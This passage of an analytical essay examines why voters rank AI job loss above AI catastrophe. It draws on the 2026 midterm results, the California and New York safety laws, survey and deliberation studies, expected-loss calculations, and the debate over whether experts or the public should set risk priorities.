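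There is weak evidence that AI mattered in races for Congress as well. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) compared the results with Newsweek's own ratings of how far each member of Congress favoured AI. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost when it was published, 13 were rated "AI boosters". This figure is hard to interpret without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would have been too, even if AI had no effect on the vote.

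The campaign groups' record has the same weakness. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by political committees focused on AI. A network funded by technology investors and the president of OpenAI lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups hostile to the industry's political influence opposed a total of ten candidates, all of whom lost. A network funded largely by Anthropic, which wants binding safety rules, backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if party rather than AI decided the races. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

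Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which counts against its own view that this was a data centre election. It attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centres, so that opposing them no longer distinguished Democrats from their opponents. That is possible, but Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new message. Two governors' races are just as hard to interpret, because Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

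Where AI did reach voters, it was mostly through concerns about electricity bills and political influence. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertising about holding the technology industry accountable. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, although some candidates warned of AI's dangers. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted Democrats to adopt its message, so its claim that Democrats had found a winning message calls for some caution. Irwin, Hashim and Ford describe similar themes in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026). They think AI influenced votes through the economy, anger about corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

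This evidence gives little support to either half of the hypothesis. Job loss was not the main complaint about data centres, and extinction was even less prominent. A hint of the fear about work appeared in focus groups run by Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, where participants called the centres "soulless" buildings in which "nobody actually works". In Michigan, young union members told Mamo that they feared spending years learning a trade and going into debt, only for AI to take the jobs. These people were worried about their place in the economy, but such conversations can't show how many based their vote on that worry.

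### Why the new laws are about safety

The best-known American AI laws focus first on catastrophe, although the public worries more about jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires reports within 72 hours. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Like the two state laws, the accord doesn't stop employers from replacing their staff with AI.

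One reason is that safety rules of this kind cost little. They apply to a handful of companies, and publishing a safety plan doesn't raise taxes or close a factory. With over 85% of the public in favour, a governor who signs such a law offends almost nobody except the companies, some of which support it. Protecting jobs would involve nearly every employer in the country, and voters would have to pay for it.

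Lawmakers also have a clearer idea of what to do about safety than about jobs. When asked how politicians could respond to workers' fears, Mamo admitted that nobody had "a robust policy response" yet. He mentioned training and rules on layoffs caused by AI, but it is hard to prove what caused a layoff. Suppose a firm buys an AI system in March, loses a big client in April and dismisses 40 people in May. Its managers may not know how many of the 40 would have stayed without the software, and if the law penalised automation, they would have a reason to blame the loss of the client.

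Experts have given legislators clearer proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe than for helping workers. Researchers who fear catastrophe have spent years working out tests, reporting rules and definitions that a legislator can copy into a bill. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, and their report helped to shape SB 53. Labour economists have proposed policies such as wage insurance, but they agree less about how much AI will change work, and so about how much help people will need.

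Organised groups matter more when few voters are paying attention. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the campaign for safety rules, and that its network helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, to Congress. When an issue decides few votes, a small number of people who care intensely can have a lot of influence, because voters are unlikely to punish a politician for listening to them. The same lack of attention would also let a politician side with the industry, so the outcome depends on which groups organise.

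Jobs do have organised defenders, though. Teachers' unions help fund one of the groups that opposed pro-industry candidates. And the committee through which Anthropic's network backs Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy, even though the network mainly fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The committee's founders evidently expected Democratic voters to respond better to talk of jobs and democracy than to talk of extinction.

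The contrast between laws and worries is also smaller than it looks, because it counts only laws with AI in the title. Governments already pay unemployment benefits, run retraining schemes and require notice of mass layoffs, and a bookkeeper who loses her job to software can use all of these. The United States spends far more on job loss than on AI catastrophe. It needed new laws on catastrophe partly because it had almost none. When AP-NORC asked in September what the government should do, people rated keeping AI under human control and protecting workers about equally important. The safety laws therefore fit what people ask of government quite well, even though they don't address what people say they worry about most.

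The balance could change in 2027. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a tougher law than those now under discussion, perhaps requiring government approval of the most powerful models, though the president would still have to sign it. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge Democrats on whether their AI policies have affected daily life. If so, a party with limited time would do better with voters by lowering electricity bills or helping laid-off workers than by preventing a disaster that people never see.

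### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Crowding out means that attention to one problem reduces attention to another. Critics of extinction warnings often claim that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. Conversely, news about layoffs could leave people with no worry to spare for catastrophe. That would be a simple explanation of why people put job loss first, and it wouldn't depend on concerns about status or money.

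Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their plans in advance, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits, then rated how concerned they were about various dangers of AI. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it but did not make it people's main worry.

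The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. If worry were a fixed quantity, concern about present harms should have fallen.

The experiments have three relevant limits. Participants spent only a minute or two reading a few headlines, while real campaigns last for months and compete for space in newspapers. They also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. A study of crowding out in politics would have to make them divide something scarce, such as a budget of $100 million or a government's time. Finally, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but for the public's ranking, it matters more whether talk of present harms distracts people from extinction.

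Research on climate change has tested the idea for longer. Psychologists in that field call it the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that as people worry more about one threat, they have less worry left for others. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test because a new and frightening danger arrived everywhere at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The residents' concern about climate change had hardly fallen by the second survey, and they rated it a bigger threat than the virus.

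Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. During the pandemic, people posted less about climate change on Twitter, but survey respondents did not report worrying less about it. Those who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate. Some people may be worriers in general, as with the technology fears described earlier, and their anxiety could hide a small tendency for one worry to displace another in everyone else.

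These results suggest that layoffs won't make people stop fearing catastrophe, but may well stop them from talking about it. The second effect matters more for politics. News coverage and legislative time are limited, so a wave of job losses could push safety off the agenda even if voters feared extinction as much as before. The pandemic is an imperfect comparison, however, because a virus and climate change have little in common, whereas AI would cause both the job losses and the catastrophe. A story about AI replacing programmers could easily remind readers that the technology is getting more powerful.

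### What talk of lost jobs does to voters

There is some evidence that campaigns to prevent AI catastrophe could backfire if they appeal to people's existing worries about jobs. Researchers in Vienna and Munich found that, across 38 European countries, people who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy. On its own, this correlation could mean that discontented people are pessimistic about everything, including AI.

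The researchers therefore ran experiments in Britain and the United States that led some participants to picture AI as replacing human labour and others to picture it as creating new work. Those who pictured replacement trusted democracy less afterwards and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

So a message about lost jobs may frighten people without making them demand anything. That would help to explain why a worry shared by most of the public has produced so few new laws on jobs. But Golin and Rauh found that when American workers learned their own occupation was more at risk than they had thought, their support for a basic income and for joining a union increased. This may be because a figure for their own occupation makes people think about what to do next, while "AI replaces workers" describes something that happens to everyone and that no voter can stop.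 Nobody seems to have tested both messages in one experiment, or added a warning about catastrophe to see which of the three makes people more likely to vote on AI.

Concrete messages have an advantage even when they aren't about jobs. A data centre, for example, has an address, an owner and a planning hearing. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked officials who supported building one nearby, while only 8% liked them, which is a clearer warning than politicians get on most other questions about AI.

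### Policies that serve one fear or both

If the same policy would help with both job loss and catastrophe, it matters less which one voters put first. The table separates lost income from lost standing because a policy can restore one without the other. The entries are rough judgments, not findings.

| Policy | Lost income | Lost standing | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development of the most powerful AI | Delays it | Delays it | Gives researchers more time |
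| Limits on data centres | May delay it | May delay it | May delay it, unless building moves abroad |
| Safety tests before release | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if the tests are good |
| A ban on automating certain jobs | Protects those workers | Protects those workers | Little effect |
| Retraining | Helps if other jobs exist | Helps if the new job is respected | No effect |
| Basic income | Replaces part of it | Little effect | No effect |

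Slowing AI down is the clearest example of a policy that addresses both worries. It would give an accountant more time to change careers and researchers more time to learn how to control the systems. But it would also delay new medicines and other benefits. In the September Politico poll, fewer than half of Americans wanted a pause.

Limits on data centres could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A farmer who votes against a data centre because of his electricity bill is also voting to slow AI, even if he has never thought about extinction. Coalitions often work this way, with members supporting the same policy for different reasons. But a local ban may only move the data centre to the next county or another country, which would save the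 farmer money without reducing the other two harms.

Safety tests, the main measure in the new laws, do almost nothing for workers. An AI system that passes every test for dangerous behaviour may be an even better replacement for a bookkeeper, because her employer can trust it. Liability rules also mostly concern safety, and even there they have limits. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk. One reason is that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

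Voters who ask only for protection from job loss could get a policy that raises the risk of catastrophe, although nobody has shown that this would happen. A government that paid for a basic income by taxing AI companies would depend on their profits and might hesitate to slow them down. If a government banned automation in some trades, companies might put more money into AI for other purposes, including AI research.

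### Votes for relief, not for preparation

Even a popular policy may bring a politician no votes if its success is invisible. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, which helps people after a flood or a storm, but not for spending on preparedness, which pays for measures beforehand that reduce the damage.

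The two political scientists estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. At that rate, a president could prevent about $150 million of flood damage by spending $10 million on defences now, but the people protected would probably never think about them. A president who cares only about winning the next election should wait for the flood, because he can then give cheques to families who will be grateful for the help.

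Voters needn't be foolish to behave like this. A family knows how much relief it received, but few people know how much their government spends on flood defences or whether the defences made any difference. If voters behave this way because they lack that information, better publicity might help.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with AI, but the comparison suggests why catastrophe has trouble becoming a political priority. Governments can help people who have lost their jobs, and politicians can earn credit for that help. The worst AI catastrophe would leave no survivors to help or to vote, so politicians could only prepare for it. If the preparation worked, voters might conclude that the danger was never real. This would give politicians a reason to put jobs first even if the public feared both harms equally.

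The safety laws in California and New York are a form of preparation, but they are weak evidence against the study's finding because they cost taxpayers very little, so politicians don't need much of a reward for passing them. A better test would be an expensive measure, such as giving up a year of economic growth to make AI safer. The study also explains why politicians have done little to retrain people before they lose their jobs, since that is preparation too. A contrast between jobs and catastrophe would miss this. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, complained after the midterms that the government was doing too little to prepare for large changes in employment.

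If voters reward politicians only for relief, they may not give AI much weight until something has gone wrong. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI, too, will become a priority only through a crisis. Waiting for a crisis would do harm in the case of job loss, but a government could still help people after the first million layoffs. In the case of catastrophe, waiting would leave time to act only if a smaller disaster came first.

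## Whether the ranking is a mistake and whether governments should follow it

Politicians may win more votes by helping people who have lost their jobs than by preventing a disaster, but that doesn't make it the right thing to do. The argument that the public has its priorities wrong, and that governments should make up for it, runs like this:

1. People rank harms to jobs and status above catastrophe.
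2. Catastrophe has the larger expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.
3. The ranking comes from bias and not from reasons.
4. Governments should therefore correct for it.

The surveys only partly support the first premise. Given a list of harms, Americans pick job loss far more often than rogue AI, but more of them worry about human survival than about their own jobs. People in French-speaking Switzerland may even put catastrophe first. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 734 residents of the region, in which 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable and 59% were as concerned about job losses. When they chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI got 21% of the answers, and preventing unemployment and supporting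 workers got 9%. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

The other three premises matter wherever people do put jobs first.

### An expected loss in dollars

Take a translator who has a 40% chance of losing $300,000 in earnings to AI. Her expected loss is 0.4 × $300,000, or $120,000. She values her life at $10 million. This doesn't mean that she would agree to die for that sum, only that she would pay about $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The two harms are equally bad for her when

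p × $10,000,000 = $120,000

where p is the probability that AI kills everyone. This gives a p of 1.2%. If she thinks the probability is higher than that, she should give extinction more weight than her job, even if she cares about nobody but herself.

The threshold depends on the assumptions, and each row below changes one of them.

| What changes | Extinction weighs more above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
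| Losing her standing and purpose would cost her the equivalent of another $200,000 | 2% |
| Extinction would come 25 years after the job loss, and she discounts later harms by 3% a year | 2.5% |
| The same, but she discounts by 5% a year | 4.1% |
| She values her life at $2 million | 6% |
| She counts everyone in her country equally, and half of them work | 0.6% |

Status makes less difference than one might expect. If the translator put the chance of extinction at 10%, her lost standing and purpose would have to be worth at least $2.2 million to her for the threat to her job to outweigh the threat of extinction.

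Discounting means giving a harm less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, a harm 25 years further off counts about half as much, so the threshold roughly doubles. The row with the lower value of life is relevant to people with little money, who can't pay much to avoid a small risk of death. This method therefore gives them a higher threshold, so a cleaner with no savings could sensibly worry about her job first in cases where a surgeon shouldn't.

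Concern for others lowers the threshold, because children and pensioners have no jobs to lose but would die with everyone else. The threshold probably falls further once we count the people who gain from automation, since nobody would gain from extinction. A client who replaces the translator with software, for example, keeps much of what he used to pay her.

### How much difference action would make

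A government also has to consider how much it can reduce each harm. If the translator puts the chance of extinction at 5%, her expected loss from it is $500,000, more than four times her expected loss from unemployment. Suppose the government has $1,000 per person to spend and could use it to cut her expected loss from unemployment by a tenth, which would be worth $12,000 to her. Spending the money on AI safety would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.12 percentage points, from 5% to 4.88%. A reduction of only 0.01 points would be worth $1,000, so the government should spend the money on jobs even though extinction is the bigger danger. A reduction of 0.5 points would be worth $50,000, so it should spend the money on safety.

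This affects the answer more than anything in the table, and we know least about it. Economists can track retrained workers' earnings for years, but nobody can observe how much a safety test reduces the chance of extinction. A voter who puts jobs first might accept every number in the example and still prefer a remedy with a track record.

Safety might still be the better use of public money, for two reasons. Some early safety measures, such as making companies report serious incidents, are very cheap. And people can prepare for threats to their own jobs by saving or learning a new skill, but they can't buy protection from rogue AI. So a government shouldn't simply set its priorities by what its citizens worry about most, even if those worries are reasonable.

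### How likely a catastrophe is

The second premise also depends on a probability on which experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun). Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has warned of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, according to the British petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

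A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a better idea of opinion in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so some researchers must have given very high numbers.

The researchers' median of 5% is well above the translator's 1.2%, but it includes futures in which people lose their influence and nobody dies. If such futures made up half of the 5%, the chance of death would be 2.5%. The question also had no deadline, so the 5% can include catastrophes that come too late to hurt the translator, such as one in 2120.

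Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that has put much money and effort into preventing AI catastrophe. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. Critics also often complain that existential risk draws attention away from other issues, but one can believe this and still accept the 5% estimate. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that much of the criticism appears in popular media, from scholars such as Timnit Gebru, and analyze it philosophically.

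Ordinary people's estimates are even less stable. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by AI Impacts, which also ran the survey of researchers, Americans gave a median chance of 11% that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment. They gave much lower numbers when choosing from buttons than when using a slider or typing an answer, perhaps because some buttons showed very low ranges.

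There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these numbers against, so they mostly reflect how convincing someone finds a chain of arguments. A person will give a low number if they expect dangerous systems to show their faults while engineers can still switch them off, and a high one if they expect a clever system to hide its faults or companies to ignore them.

Nobody can show that the probability is above 1.2%, but anyone confident that it is lower has to think that at least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey were badly wrong. The second premise is plausible for someone who accepts a figure close to the researchers' median, but it is little help in deciding what a government should fund until somebody can estimate what the money would achieve.

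### Misjudged danger or different values

People who rank harms differently from the expected-loss calculation aren't necessarily biased. They may care about things that it leaves out.

In *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out that the United States was spending over $100 billion a year on fighting terrorism, which killed about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances. Many scholars attribute such spending to voters misjudging danger. To test this, Friedman asked 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. Each person saw two risks at a time and answered questions such as which had killed more Americans in the past year or which the federal government should spend more to reduce. A risk's score was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

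Respondents knew a good deal about which risks kill more people. They got 72% of the comparisons right, and their ranking correlated with actual deaths at 0.82. But their estimates of a risk's harm explained little of how they wanted to spend public money. The best predictors were how unfair they thought the risk was to its victims and how responsible they thought the government was for reducing it. The table gives ranks out of 100.

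| Risk | Spending priority | Harm last year | Unfair to victims | Government's responsibility | Harm in a disastrous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 3 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 96 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 95 | 93 | 69 | 97 |

Friedman's statistical model suggests why AI came so far below terrorism. Terrorism won 80% of its comparisons on spending and AI won 26%, a gap of 54 points. Multiplying the differences between the two risks by the weights in Friedman's model, unfairness accounts for about 24 of those points, government responsibility for 16, expected growth of the problem for 8 and current harm for only 3. (The model's other terms make up the rest.)

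This seems to weaken the third premise. If people set priorities by fairness and responsibility, it is hard to call them mistaken, since reasonable people disagree about both. Similar judgments could explain a preference for protecting jobs. The translator did nothing to deserve losing her clients, and governments have paid unemployment benefits for generations.

But AI may be an exception, because some of those value judgments probably depended on a belief about facts. People are unlikely to see a danger as unfair to its victims if they don't expect it to have any. Respondents thought AI could do less harm in a disastrous year than choking or bicycle accidents could. They ranked nuclear war 21st for spending even though it hadn't hurt anyone lately either, so people can give fairly high priority to a disaster that has not happened if they believe it could.

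In a follow-up survey, people were more likely to call a risk unfair if its victims had no control over it, and more likely to hold the government responsible if the risk affected many citizens who couldn't protect themselves. An AI catastrophe would meet all these conditions. Someone who came to believe in the risk might therefore rank it higher without changing her values.

The study has limits as a guide to AI today. Friedman published it years before most people had used a chatbot. It covered only dangers to life, so job loss was not among the 100 risks. Friedman also admits that people might call a risk unfair to justify a policy they already want.

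An older study, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, suggests the opposite. It surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, and 150 other people. It found that worry largely explained who wanted more action, and that worry depended largely on how probable people thought the risks were. The experts gave lower probabilities than the others did. In Friedman's model, by contrast, worry didn't clearly predict priorities once fairness and responsibility were included. The results may differ because the older study let people ask for action on every risk, so they didn't have to decide whose safety the government should pay for first.

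### Whether discussion changes people's minds

If people put jobs first out of ignorance, they should change their ranking after learning more. Deliberative polls can test whether they do. The organisers give a representative sample of people balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and compare their opinions before and afterwards. The better polls also survey a control group that doesn't take part.

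Discussion has tended to make people more favourable to AI. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian poll with a control group on three uses of AI: settling refugees, helping welfare recipients into work, and deciding on parole. Participants became more supportive of these uses as they learned about them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 discussion of AI agents among 503 people from the United States and India. They were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but open to it if a user had to approve each action first. Six technology companies collaborated on that project, and the poll was about how to use agents, so it was unlikely to produce alarm about extinction.

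The Swiss survey led to an assembly that is more relevant to the question. In November 2025, 40 residents spent four days hearing from experts and politicians and then writing proposals. They settled on five issues, including work, where they asked for help with changing careers and a levy on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses. They also wanted to "guarantee dignity", along with human and financial support, for people who lose their jobs to AI. None of the five issues was catastrophe, although more people in the earlier survey had been concerned about uncontrollable AI than about jobs. The fear of losing control appears only in the preamble, where participants called AI a good servant and a bad master and asked for limits on what it may decide by itself. On average, they ended the four days with a better opinion of AI.

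This might mean that people who think carefully about AI still care most about the harms closest to them. But the assembly had to write proposals for Switzerland, which can change its own unemployment insurance but can't do much about American or Chinese AI companies. According to the EPFL AI Center, the speakers talked about how AI works, Swiss projects, data security and regulation, and an assembly that spent a day on extinction might have chosen differently.

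The Harvard event, by contrast, was entirely about extinction. Afterwards, the audience gave a higher estimate of the risk, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But the attendees had chosen to come, and only about half of the 180 completed both surveys. The speaker, Nate Soares, was discussing a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he was also one of the study's two authors. The other author chaired the conversation and put counterarguments to him.

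The statement they agreed with compared extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and did not mention jobs. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that some people may reject the statement because they don't think AI is comparable to the other two dangers, though they may still think AI is a large danger.

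Most attempts to persuade people have had much less effect. In the AI Impacts poll, reading one argument for AI risk led 20% of people to raise their estimate and 15% to lower it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Some people read a control "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and found it about as compelling as the real ones. In an earlier round, which included counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Experts who read short texts on AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* hardly changed their views either.

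People's conclusions seem to depend heavily on who chooses the material, so one can't assume that a better-informed public would put catastrophe first. That counts against ignorance as the cause of the ranking, but not against every kind of bias. A person who is numb to large numbers might still be numb after four days of discussion. None of these events asked people to weigh job loss against catastrophe, but the design of Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* would suit that purpose. In October 2025, 202 Americans discussed a Colorado law on AI in fields such as work and health care, and 273 others served as a control group.

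### Experts against the public

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' ranking of environmental dangers with the public's. The public's top health concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, but the experts thought neither deserved a high level of concern. The experts gave a high rank to indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, while the public put it near the bottom. The agency noticed that its budget followed the public's ranking.

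The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks governments should usually side with experts in such cases. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Paul Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) argues that people misjudge risks because they rely on examples they remember, which is called availability. He argues that talking to one another makes this worse, since people talk more about vivid dangers and those dangers then become more vivid. For example, people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. If voters' fears work like this, a government that follows them will spend money where it saves few lives.

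Sunstein developed the idea in a 2005 book, also called *Laws of Fear*. According to Cultural Cognition Project (2016), he blames public conflict over risk on quick intuitive thinking and proposes giving more power to expert agencies that are insulated from politics. But *Laws of Fear* (2005), a hostile review in *America* magazine, says the book also includes an "anti-catastrophe principle", which reserves regulatory precaution for potentially catastrophic dangers. So a follower of Sunstein could ignore most public fears and still want strict rules for the most powerful AI.

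Slovic draws a different lesson from his own research, crediting ordinary people with a "rival rationality" that takes in more than the number of deaths. *Rating the Risks*, an early study by his group, supports him. It found that experts' ratings of risk followed annual deaths so closely that experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing, while laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. Laypeople also considered what might happen in a bad year. Almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. They may have been far too pessimistic, but it is sensible to consider the worst year as well as the average one. Judged by annual deaths alone, for example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is zero until the year it happens.

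*Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), goes further and argues that people's views of risk express their values, including what kind of society they want to live in. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic's (2006) reply to Sunstein, adds that such worldviews shape experts' judgments too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's judgments as faulty reasoning. In 1994, Senator Joseph Biden had already called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that Americans would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis.

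But respect for the public's values is only a limited reason to follow its ranking, because whether a future AI system could escape human control doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a good society. If the public is wrong about it, the people who die will include those who disagreed. *Fear of Democracy* itself concedes one good defence of Sunstein's approach, that expert analysis can keep the law out of divisive fights over whose values it endorses.

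The larger problem for the fourth premise is that AI experts have no figures comparable to those for radon. They disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is near zero or near certainty, so a government that wanted to correct the public would first have to choose which experts to believe. Many of these experts work for companies that have a financial stake in the answer. It is also unclear whether experts want what the premise assumes, since only 3% of the AI researchers in the survey described earlier named extinction as their main worry.

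A government may not have to overrule anyone, however. Most people who board a plane never think about air safety when they vote, but they still expect the government to inspect the plane. AI safety could be similar, since large majorities support the kind of rules that some states have already passed. The conflict would arise over expensive measures, such as a long pause that most voters opposed.

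*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes splitting such decisions between citizens and experts. Citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, experts would diagnose technical failures, and citizens would review afterwards whether officials had acted properly. For example, an assembly might accept a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster in return for faster medical progress. But experts would then have to determine whether a particular system stayed under that limit, which they currently can't do.

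### People who can't vote

So far the argument has been only about people alive now. Future people can't vote or answer polls, but anyone who counts their lives equally with present ones will find the second premise much easier to accept. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth as much as saving 100 million people.

That conclusion should worry even those who like it, because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today if someone claimed the sacrifice made extinction very slightly less likely. Discounting future lives would avoid this problem. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as about 7,100 deaths in 300 years. But people usually discount money because later generations will probably be richer, and being richer doesn't make a death less bad. It seems more honest to admit that nobody knows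 how many people will live or what today's choices will do for them.

Another response is that people who never exist can't be harmed, so extinction wrongs only those it kills. Even on this view, future people who do come to exist have some claims. If humanity survives but permanently loses its influence to AI, a girl born in 2090 would live in a world that she had no say in and couldn't change, and she could fairly complain about the people who allowed it. She would also have an interest in the medicines and wealth that AI might bring, so her claims don't all favour caution.

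Voters disagree about how much governments owe to the future, most clearly on climate change. In Friedman's survey, Democrats ranked it 6th of the 100 risks for federal spending and Republicans ranked it 69th. Friedman asks why some people think governments have more responsibility to prevent possible future harm than to pay for proven ways of saving lives today, but leaves the question open. A legislature could appoint someone to speak for future people, but the appointee would have to guess what those people want and could easily speak for whoever appointed them instead.

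### Protecting work and standing for their own sake

The expected-loss argument counts a job as a sum of money, and a total doesn't show who bears the losses. Suppose AI makes 90 people in a village $5,000 a year richer and ten people $40,000 a year poorer. The village gains $50,000 a year overall, but most people would think it owed the ten something. Extinction doesn't raise this question, because it would affect everyone alike. A government might therefore have a duty to displaced workers even if their losses are smaller than the expected loss from catastrophe.

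Standing is a harder case. By the rough estimate given earlier, losing it harms mental health nearly as much as losing money does. But a government can't raise everyone's rank. If it protects the senior copywriter's lead over a junior colleague who has caught up by using AI, it holds back the junior, who may have the better claim.

Respect in a wider sense isn't scarce in this way. A benefits office can treat every claimant courteously, and a country can stop regarding people without jobs as failures, without anyone else losing by it. The unemployed Germans became happier when they retired and nobody expected them to work any more, which suggests that this would help. The Swiss assembly seems to have asked for this kind of dignity. A government could provide it and also pay for AI safety, since courtesy costs very little.
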